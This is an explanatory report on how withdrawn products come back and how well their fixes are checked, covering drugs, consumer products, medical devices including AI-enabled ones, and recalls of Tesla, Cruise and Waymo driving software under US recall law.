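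A full return took until 2019, when the FDA approved the drug again for women under 65 with no history of cardiovascular disease. BioSpace's *Alfasigma USA Reintroduces IBS-C Drug Zelnorm to U.S. Market* credits the return to "multiple safety studies" carried out in the meantime. *Current Treatment Options and Therapeutic Insights for Gastrointestinal Dysmotility* reports no significant cardiovascular events linked to the drug among patients with at most one cardiac risk factor. The evidence that the drug worked was older. *Tegaserod for Irritable Bowel Syndrome With Constipation in Women* (Shah, Lacy and colleagues, 2021) had to rely on four twelve-week trials from almost twenty years earlier to analyse its benefits in the newly approved group.

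The Italian company Alfasigma, not Novartis, brought tegaserod back. It bought the drug in 2019 and relaunched it, then took it off the US market from 30 June 2022. MDedge's *Irritable bowel syndrome therapy removed from market (again)* and Managed Healthcare Executive's *Alfasigma Withdraws Zelnorm from Market* both report the company's explanation that this was a business decision unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Anyone who looked only at whether tegaserod was on sale would have counted the second withdrawal as another safety failure. A drug may be hard to sell profitably when the group of patients who can take it most safely is small.

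### What binds a returned drug

When alosetron returned to the market in 2002, its restrictions were based on an agreement between the FDA and the manufacturer. A 2007 law gave such restrictions a stronger legal basis by creating the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. According to an FDA approval letter for a generic version of alosetron, the agency may require a REMS if it decides that one is necessary for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. Once the law was in force, the FDA treated alosetron's existing programme as a REMS.

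A REMS can go beyond a warning on the label and make a sale depend on what the doctor, the pharmacist and the patient each do. It also covers copies of the drug. The FDA approved the first generic alosetron in 2015 with a separate but comparable programme, so a rival could not avoid the restrictions by selling a generic. The FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* and ACP Internist's *New safety notice issued for alosetron hydrochloride (Lotronex)* (2016) describe how the rules for alosetron loosened in stages.

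| Year | Conditions on alosetron |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Doctors enrol with the manufacturer and agree to report serious harms |
| 2010 | Doctors complete training and enrol; patients sign a form acknowledging the risks; pharmacists accept only paper prescriptions bearing a programme sticker |
| 2016 | Training becomes voluntary; an information sheet replaces the signed form; the sticker requirement ends and electronic prescriptions are allowed |
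| 2023 | The programme ends; the boxed warning and patient guide remain |

The FDA published its reasons for ending the programme. Reports of serious harm had been stable since 2002, with no increase in severe outcomes. In a large database of health records, the agency found that women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020 developed ischaemic colitis at the rate given on the label. Surveyed doctors still understood the risks, and the number of patients was falling.

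The analysis of health records is the strongest part of this evidence because it counts cases among a known number of users. Case reports are incomplete, since they depend on doctors and patients choosing to file them, and a stable number of reports could mean a higher rate if fewer people are taking the drug. The analysis also confirms that alosetron remained as risky as described on its label. Two decades of restrictions had limited who faced that risk and prepared them for it.

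The main difference between this kind of return and most AI reinstatements is that the company needed permission both to bring the product back and to relax the conditions. The FDA also explained its reasons publicly, so outsiders could check whether they were good.

### How long drug companies stay careful

Restrictions on one drug do not show whether its maker became more careful with the others. Haunschild, who also co-wrote the study of voluntary and ordered car recalls, examined that wider question with Polidoro and Chandler in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They asked why organisations that have learned from a disaster sometimes go back to their old ways.

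The researchers developed their theory from two NASA accidents, the losses of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They then tested it on every pharmaceutical company that introduced an FDA-approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies, or 33%, had a serious drug error in that period. Such errors could lead to a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning, or the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug.

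The researchers treated more drug testing and more scientific articles on new clinical trials as signs of a focus on safety, and more patent applications as a sign of a focus on innovation. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more about trials. The drop in patenting and the rise in safety work both faded within the eight years the data cover.

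Polidoro's explanation, as summarised in *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review), is that pressure on the company eases. Reporters and the public move on, and a period without accidents makes people inside the company feel safe. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent. Staff turnover, reorganisations and new executives also make it easier to forget.

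Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned this account into a simulation. In their model a serious error raises the attention a company gives to safety, and the attention then drains away at a rate proportional to how much is left. Between errors it therefore follows

A(t) = A(0) × e^(−t/T)

where A(0) is the attention just after the error, t is the time since then, and T sets how slowly attention fades. If T were two years, half the attention would be gone after about 17 months. That value of T is invented for illustration. In the model, a company's knowledge of how to prevent errors gradually follows its attention, upwards and then downwards, and errors become more likely as knowledge declines. The next error starts the cycle again. Liu and Triantis added no new data, so their simulation shows that fading attention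 could produce such cycles, without showing how fast attention fades in any real company.

The drug company study measures attention and activity, not whether patients came to less harm. A company may run more trials after an error because the FDA demands them, and may publish more articles to repair a product's reputation. Patent applications may fall because the error cost the company money. A later drop in testing is also ambiguous, since a company that has finished investigating a problem has less left to test. Kalaignanam and colleagues counted injuries in their study of cars, but looked only two years ahead. Neither study shows how long customers remain safer after a company's serious failure.

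Even so, the fading is a reason to be wary of precautions that depend only on a company's continued interest. Alosetron's maker could not drop the restrictions when attention moved elsewhere, because the decision belonged to the FDA. Doctors' training gives some idea of what happens when a precaution is voluntary. After the FDA made the training optional in 2016, the number of prescribers who completed it kept falling, though this may be partly because fewer patients were taking the drug.

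## Failed repairs and returning designs in consumer products and medical devices

A maker can usually repair a phone or a medical device, but not a drug. The repair may not work, however, and owners may keep using the faulty version. Even if the repair works and owners adopt it, a later product can reuse the faulty design.

### The Galaxy Note 7: a replacement with its own fault

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone on 19 August 2016, and reports of fires soon followed. On 2 September it announced a worldwide exchange. It blamed batteries from one supplier, Samsung SDI, and gave customers phones with batteries from another, Amperex Technology. But some replacement phones also caught fire, as Humrick (2017) recounts in *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*.

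At the first recall, Samsung said it had carried out "a thorough investigation", according to bit-tech's *Samsung investigation blames batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017). It stopped making, selling and exchanging the Galaxy Note 7 on 10 October. Three days later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a second formal recall, which covered 1.9 million phones, including the million recalled in September. Justia's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* reproduces the notice. Samsung had received 96 US reports of overheating batteries, 23 of them since the first recall.

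Samsung then assigned more than 700 engineers to the problem. They built a facility that automatically charged and discharged phones until it reproduced the fires, and tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. Samsung hired two outside laboratories, UL and Exponent, to examine the batteries and electronics, and a third firm, TÜV Rheinland, to examine assembly and shipping.

Investigators found two unrelated faults. Each battery contained two electrodes, long strips of metal foil wound together with a thin insulating layer between them. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits and can catch fire. In the Samsung SDI batteries, the outer pouch was too tight at one corner, which bent an electrode and stretched the insulation. The Amperex pouch had enough room, but poor welding had left sharp points that could reach the neighbouring electrode. UL and Exponent found that the phone's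 electronics had not contributed to either failure.

Samsung's first diagnosis was therefore correct but incomplete. The first batteries were faulty, but Samsung wrongly assumed that batteries without that fault were safe. An X-ray would have revealed the first fault and taking a battery apart would have revealed the second, but Samsung's quality checks had included neither test, according to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*. The pullback also added to the problem, as Samsung partly blamed the rush to replace the first phones, according to MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017).

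Samsung was sensible to pull the phone before anyone fully understood the cause, since every week of delay would have meant more fires. Sending out replacements with the same partial understanding was much riskier. Samsung took two weeks to decide on the exchange, but did not explain both faults until 15 weeks after it stopped production.

Samsung (2017) announced an eight-point battery check, including X-rays and extreme testing, and appointed four outside advisers, three of them university professors. It also added more space and brackets around the battery and new software to control charging. Humrick reports that the next flagship phone, the Galaxy S8, would benefit from these changes. Institutional learning requires this kind of change, which extends beyond repairing one product. The announcement alone cannot show whether the changes worked, since that depends on how often batteries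 failed in later models.

The Note 7 returned in July 2017. Samsung sold 400,000 refurbished phones in South Korea as the "Fan Edition", with different batteries and a price about 30% lower, according to Fortune's *Samsung’s Exploding Galaxy Note 7 Phone Is Coming Back From the Dead* (2017). These phones had been repaired, but the replacements from the September 2016 exchange had also seemed to be, and customers had no way to tell the difference until the fires resumed.

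### The Rock 'n Play: withdrawn from shops but still in homes

By mid-January 2017, Samsung had recovered 97% of the Note 7s sold in the United States. Pamela Gilbert, a former CPSC executive director, told Consumerist (*Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures*, 2017) that this rate was "almost unheard of" and that recovery rates were often below 50%. A company can therefore withdraw a product from sale while many of the dangerous units remain in use.

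Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play inclined sleepers from 2009 until it recalled them in April 2019. The recall notice cited more than 30 deaths, many after babies had rolled over while unrestrained. In January 2023 the company and the regulator announced the recall again. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023) put the total at about 100 deaths, at least eight after the first announcement. Fisher-Price said that in some cases it could not confirm the circumstances or that the product was a Rock 'n Play.

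Most of the roughly 70 additional deaths had apparently happened before the 2019 recall, but nobody had yet reported them. The original notice therefore included perhaps a third of the deaths that had already occurred. Any count of harm on the day of a pullback may be similarly incomplete, which makes it a poor baseline for judging whether safety later improved.

In *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), a CPSC commissioner blamed the terms of the recall. Only people who had bought a sleeper in the previous six months could get a refund, and a full refund required a receipt. Everyone else got a voucher for more Fisher-Price products. The company warned of a three-to-four-month delay, by which time many babies would have outgrown the sleeper. It also placed the recall information deep in its website. The commissioner pointed out that companies save money when customers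 do not take part in a recall.

Note 7 owners, by contrast, could get a full refund or another phone for a product that had cost at least $850. But poor terms may not fully explain the later deaths. On the same day, the CPSC re-announced the recall of a similar sleeper from another company, Kids2. Hoehn-Saric (2023), in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric*, put its toll at 15 deaths, including four since the recall. A recalled sleeper may alarm its owner less than a phone that could catch fire, because a sleeper that has worked for one baby can seem safe for the next.

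Outsiders could not check how many Rock 'n Plays remained in homes. US law restricts what the CPSC may publish about a company's product, and the commissioner had to negotiate with Fisher-Price over how many deaths to state. The company was free to publish the return figures itself.

Fisher-Price also still sold an Infant-to-Toddler Rocker, which the commissioner linked to at least 13 deaths. The CPSC had warned parents in 2022 not to let babies sleep in it. By then Congress had banned infant sleep products that slope more than 10 degrees, but it was unclear whether the ban covered a product the company called a rocker. The recall applied to one product, but the danger may have come from a shape several products shared.

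### How a recalled device can have successors

Medical device designs are easier to trace from one product to the next because most US makers must name an earlier device, called a predicate, that theirs resembles. Under section 510(k) of US drug and device law, a maker can get clearance without a clinical trial if the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate legally on the market. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the test. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

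The law rules out predicates that the FDA removed from the market on its own initiative or that a court found to be adulterated or misbranded, but not devices that their makers recalled voluntarily. Almost all recalls are voluntary. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress, counted 3,934 device recalls over five fiscal years, all of them voluntary, and the FDA last ordered one in 1992. A voluntary recall can protect patients sooner than an ordered one, but it also keeps the design available as a basis for new devices.

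*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the consequences of this rule. The study covered all 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that had a class I recall from 2017 to 2021. Class I is the most serious category, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The study traced each device's history, its predicates and the later devices that cited it as a predicate.

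- Of the 156 devices, 44 (28%) had already had an earlier class I recall.
- The researchers could identify predicates for 127 devices, and 56 of these (44%) relied on one with a class I recall.
- Makers had used 104 of the devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a class I recall.

Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices whose predicates had class I recalls with a matched group whose predicates had none. The first group had 6.4 times the risk of a later class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower bound is large.

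The FDA replied that fewer than 150 recalls in five years was small compared with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway (Herper, 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). Taken at face value, those figures mean about one device in 800 was recalled, and multiplying that rate by 6.4 still gives less than 1%, so the FDA has a point about the absolute risk. But the FDA compared five years of recalls with every device that had ever gone through the pathway, some of which may no longer be in use. Each recall can also affect many patients. Kadakia told Scripps News that the average recall covered 10,000 devices (*FDA loophole led to years of unsafe medical devices*).

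### Inherited faults or risky families?

A matched comparison can rule out only differences in the features that researchers match on, so it cannot establish that a descendant inherited its predicate's fault. Some families of devices are more dangerous than others. An infusion pump that fails can kill a patient, so its descendants would have more class I recalls than those of a simpler device even if no fault were passed down. The type of device may matter a great deal. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices approved through the FDA's stricter process, which requires clinical trials, had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall that 510(k) devices had. This is presumably because the stricter process is for riskier products.

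A careless manufacturer could also produce several generations of bad devices for different reasons. After one serious recall, the company and the FDA may examine everything related to it more closely, as Rhee found with car makers that detected one error and then others.

Eric Henry, who advises device makers at the law firm King & Spalding, also objected in an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, that a device may have been sound when its successor copied it and been recalled because of a later change, and that makers often correct the fault. The 6.4 figure includes any later class I recall, whatever its cause, so it does not measure recurrence of the same failure.

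Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, so in most cases the new device's maker could not have avoided the predicate by checking its record. A ban on using recalled predicates would have affected roughly one in nine of the devices that Kadakia's team could trace. When the predicate was recalled later, someone would have had to re-examine the new device. Henry recommends that makers do this by monitoring the devices theirs descend from.

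Everhart and colleagues published a larger study on the same day, covering 35,176 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 4,007 (11%) later had a class I or moderate-risk class II recall. According to MedTech Dive, devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Kadakia's team found a much stronger association, but the larger study included milder recalls and compared devices with the average, not with devices that had no recalled predicates. Everhart and colleagues also concluded more cautiously that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules.

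They also found that devices based on older predicates had fewer recalls, whereas the FDA had proposed in 2018 to steer makers towards newer ones. An older device has had more time for its faults to emerge. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance dropped the focus on age and advised makers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls. This advice is not binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the guidance as "Under Construction". Kadakia's co-authors say that only Congress can close the gap.

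### How long a recall stays open

The FDA terminates a recall when it decides that the maker has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. Termination is the closest thing to official confirmation of a repair, but it comes late. GAO found that 62% of the recalls begun in the five years it reviewed were ongoing. Class I recalls that had ended took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years. Only 98 of the 350 class I recalls had ended, so the final average will probably be higher.

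The FDA causes part of the delay. It aims to terminate a recall within three months of the maker completing it, but it missed that target in 74% of cases. Agency officials told GAO that they often had too few staff to review makers' progress reports or check in person that hospitals had acted. An open recall may therefore mean that the fault remains, or that the maker fixed it a year ago and the FDA has not yet terminated the recall. Trade associations complained that leaving recalls open could put patients off devices that were now safe.

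A small share of the devices that pass the stricter approval process are also recalled more than once. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. Of the 68 that had a serious recall, 15 had more than one. Few features of the devices or their trials predicted which ones would fail, and the researchers concluded that monitoring after approval was critical.

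### Devices that use AI

Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices are uncommon but tend to come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them, most for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 events, 43% happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, and 59% were unresolved when the study ended. The average of three events per recalled device overstates how often repairs failed, because one underlying problem could produce several entries.

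Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

| Feature of the AI-enabled device | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
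| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

After Ren and colleagues accounted for other features, the link between missing study information and recall became much weaker. The estimated hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high when this information was missing, with a 95% range from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect. The difference between software alone and software with hardware held up better, with a hazard ratio of 4.45. Lack of testing may therefore matter less than the simple comparison suggests, but 43 recalls are too few to be sure.

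Makers and users of recalled devices most often reported problems with use, meaning that people did not use the device as its maker expected. A maker can find such problems only by watching how people use the device in clinics, so a test on stored scans would probably miss them.

AI developers also build on recent designs. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared under 510(k) in 2024 and found that 64.5% of their main predicates also used AI. The FDA had cleared the predicates shared by more than one of the new devices a median of 1.4 years earlier. Among the recalled devices in Ren's study, the median time from approval to recall was 458 days, or about 1.3 years. A developer could therefore easily base a product on a predecessor whose faults have not yet been found. Neither Lee's team nor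 Ren's tested whether recalled AI devices tended to descend from other recalled ones.

The low recall rate for software alone may partly reflect labelling. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not call recalls, and a company that can correct its product remotely may fix a fault without creating a recall record.

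## Driving software under recall law

In the United States, an update that fixes a safety defect in driving software counts as a recall, even if the company can send it to every car overnight. The company must file a public report about it. Driving software is therefore the most widely used kind of AI whose pullbacks leave a detailed public record.

Three companies have records long enough to follow. Tesla sells cars whose software steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, built driverless taxis.

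### How a software recall works

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires manufacturers to report safety defects. A manufacturer that decides its product has such a defect must send NHTSA a defect report within five working days. The report includes the number of vehicles, the defect, the remedy and a dated account of the events that led the company to act. The manufacturer must then notify owners and report each quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy.

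In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles over "rolling stops". In October 2020 it had given some testers of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software a function that let the car enter an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph without stopping first. The function worked only where every road had a limit of 30 mph or less and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on a recall the next day and filed its report a week later. Tesla knew of no collisions. It planned to send the update wirelessly in early February and post letters to owners in March. A recall-tracking page, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, lists the completion rate as 100%.

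NHTSA can step in before and after a recall. Before a recall, it can open a preliminary evaluation, expand it into an engineering analysis, and order the maker to act if it finds a defect. Afterwards, it can open a recall query to demand records and examine whether the remedy was adequate. If it wasn't, the agency can order a better one.

Recall completion rates are less informative for software than for hardware like the Galaxy Note 7, because a company that updates cars remotely can reach nearly all of them within months. It is harder to determine whether the update fixed the fault.

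### Tesla: stop signs and inattentive drivers

Tesla had designed the rolling stop deliberately, so its engineers had no fault to find and only had to switch the function off. Tesla told NHTSA that the function would stay off in later releases. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, a notice to owners, described the recall as proactive, although Tesla had already met with the regulator twice. Chief executive Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). A company that denies a function was unsafe has little reason of its own to keep it switched off.

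Incomplete stops were an issue again a year later, in February 2023, when Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included not coming to a complete stop. In October 2025 Tesla brought back a more aggressive driving profile called Mad Max, and some drivers reported that their cars rolled through stop signs. NHTSA said it had contacted Tesla.

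The withdrawn behaviour has returned at least occasionally, but these reports do not establish that Tesla switched the old function back on, so it is unclear whether the company broke its promise. The software may instead have learned the behaviour from human drivers, who often roll through stop signs, because since 2024 it has relied heavily on neural networks trained on video of human driving. Inspectors can check whether a named function is off, but they have no equivalent setting to check for a learned behaviour.

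NHTSA has also investigated more dangerous failures. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas over running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A year later it was reviewing a petition, covering about 1,000 vehicles, that claimed Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). The agency sometimes clears the company. In July 2026 it closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

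The largest recall concerned Autopilot, an older system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes but set aside more than half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. The agency began raising its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. The company conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings.

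In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation, concluding that the controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances, and opened a recall query the same day. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. It had also tested the old and new software with the driver-facing camera covered and could not find any difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Drivers had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis proving that the changes would improve safety.

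Twenty crashes do not establish that the update failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. NHTSA's test with the covered camera is better evidence because it compared the system before and after the update, though only under one condition. By July 2025, 15 months after NHTSA expressed doubts about the remedy, Tesla had applied it to 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.6%, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

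Tesla often answers criticism of its software with crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles. This comparison makes the software look safer than it is, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. It also doesn't show whether the December 2023 update worked. Tesla would have to compare crash rates for similar cars on similar roads before and after the update to show that.

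### Cruise: a remedy that never faced a real test

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the car pulled over. Cruise disputed this and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging to officials. They blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. Haunschild and Rhee associate this defensiveness with outside pressure, though here it came before the suspension.

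Two days after California ordered the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars in the rest of the country, voluntarily but under heavy pressure. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. The chief executive resigned that month, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff in December.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Shortly before the crash, it had published a study claiming 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. A million miles is far too few to reveal a fault that rare, so the software could compare favourably with human drivers in the study and still be dangerous.

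In spring 2024 Cruise sent cars back to Phoenix with human drivers, then let the software drive with a person ready to take over, and later added other cities. It never resumed public rides without a driver. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because the company had left the dragging out of its crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

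General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost and time needed to expand. It has since said that Cruise's technology will contribute to a system that lets drivers of private cars look away from the road, planned for 2028. No similar dragging became public after the recall, but Cruise drove so little without supervision afterward that this is almost no evidence that the remedy worked. The end of the business can't count as a safety lesson either, because General Motors gave commercial reasons for it.

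### Waymo: what the school buses recorded

Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed truck, in 672 that June after one hit a utility pole, and in 1,212 in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains. Its recall over school buses is the most informative because the buses carried cameras that Waymo did not control.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why the company's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. Waymo had programmed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature worked until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking a school bus.

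Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo sent a fix to all its cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after the fix was complete, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo called the recall voluntary, but NHTSA had opened an evaluation on 17 October, so Astvansh and colleagues would have counted it as involuntary.

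In Austin, Texas, all 519 of the school district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor screens the footage and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. The dates in the table come from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* and *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

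| Period | Reported Waymo violations in Austin | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | Not yet in every car |
| 1 December 2025 | 1 | In every car; recall not yet filed |
| 11 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 5 | In every car; recall filed |

On 20 November the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they pointed out that five violations had occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. But all five happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix, so they show that its assurance was premature but not that the fix failed. The six later violations are stronger evidence that it did.

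After the update, the rate of violations by Waymo's cars fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.7, with six in eight weeks. School holidays probably took up three of those weeks, however, which would put the later rate at about 1.1 per week of school. These small numbers are consistent with the "material improvement" Waymo reported to FOX 7 Austin, but the danger continued.

A later incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software update that stops cars from trying to avoid blocking a bus cannot correct a remote worker's misreading of the picture. As with Samsung's second set of batteries, removing one cause had left another in place.

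Waymo kept operating throughout. NHTSA asked about a pause in an email of 24 November, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), but Waymo refused the district's request, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It did join the district in December for a four-hour test with seven buses, and more violations followed. This was hardly a pullback in the ordinary sense, since passengers could use the service as before.

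Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, complained that "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is somewhat unfair, because an ordinary driver only occasionally meets a stopped school bus, while Waymo receives the citations for a whole fleet. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with buses. Human drivers also committed nearly all of the more than 7,000 violations the district recorded, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. Pickford's complaint still has some merit, because Waymo can correct every car at once, so people can reasonably expect it to eliminate a known error quickly.

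Waymo's chief safety officer told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That may be a good reason to welcome the cars in general, but it does not address the complaint about buses, because none of the recalled cars had hit anyone while passing one and a crash rate does not include faults that have not yet caused a crash.

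On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

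Both statements could be true. The period after the update was much longer than the roughly two months before it, so most incidents could have happened after the update even if the weekly rate dropped sharply. If Waymo's claim is right, the improvement since March is substantial. Schools were open for roughly 24 weeks between then and the query, and at the lower rate of 0.7 a week, Austin alone would have issued more than a dozen citations. But a citation depends on a camera and a police decision, and not every district has cameras on its buses. The query remains open, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

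Waymo responded to a later fault with the kind of precaution it had refused in Austin. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. That day, Waymo began restricting driving at times and in places with a higher risk of such floods, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the restrictions as an interim remedy while the company developed a final one. Waymo may have learned to limit the risk from a fault before it has a fix, or avoiding floods may simply cost it less than staying off the road during school hours.

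### What outsiders learned because of the law

Recall law made Waymo disclose the causes. Without a duty to file, Austin's parents would have had only the videos and Waymo's assurance that it had updated the software. They would probably not have known that an earlier update had introduced the fault, or that the company linked only 12 citations to it. The district had recorded 19 violations by the same date, so the company's explanation did not account for at least seven. That gap suggested, as early as December 2025, that the remedy might not cover everything.

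The law also allowed NHTSA to review a recall after the company had declared it complete. The agency learned from questioning Tesla that part of the Autopilot remedy was optional. An outsider could have noticed the setting in a car, but could not have made Tesla report how many drivers used it or what testing the company had done.

Some of the best evidence came from outside the recall process. School bus cameras installed to enforce traffic law recorded Waymo's violations, and California suspended Cruise under the state's own permit rules. Companies write their own defect reports, and Cruise's false crash report shows why such accounts need checking. The cameras could check Waymo's account because its cars break the rules on public streets. The operator of a hosted chatbot has no comparable outside observer.

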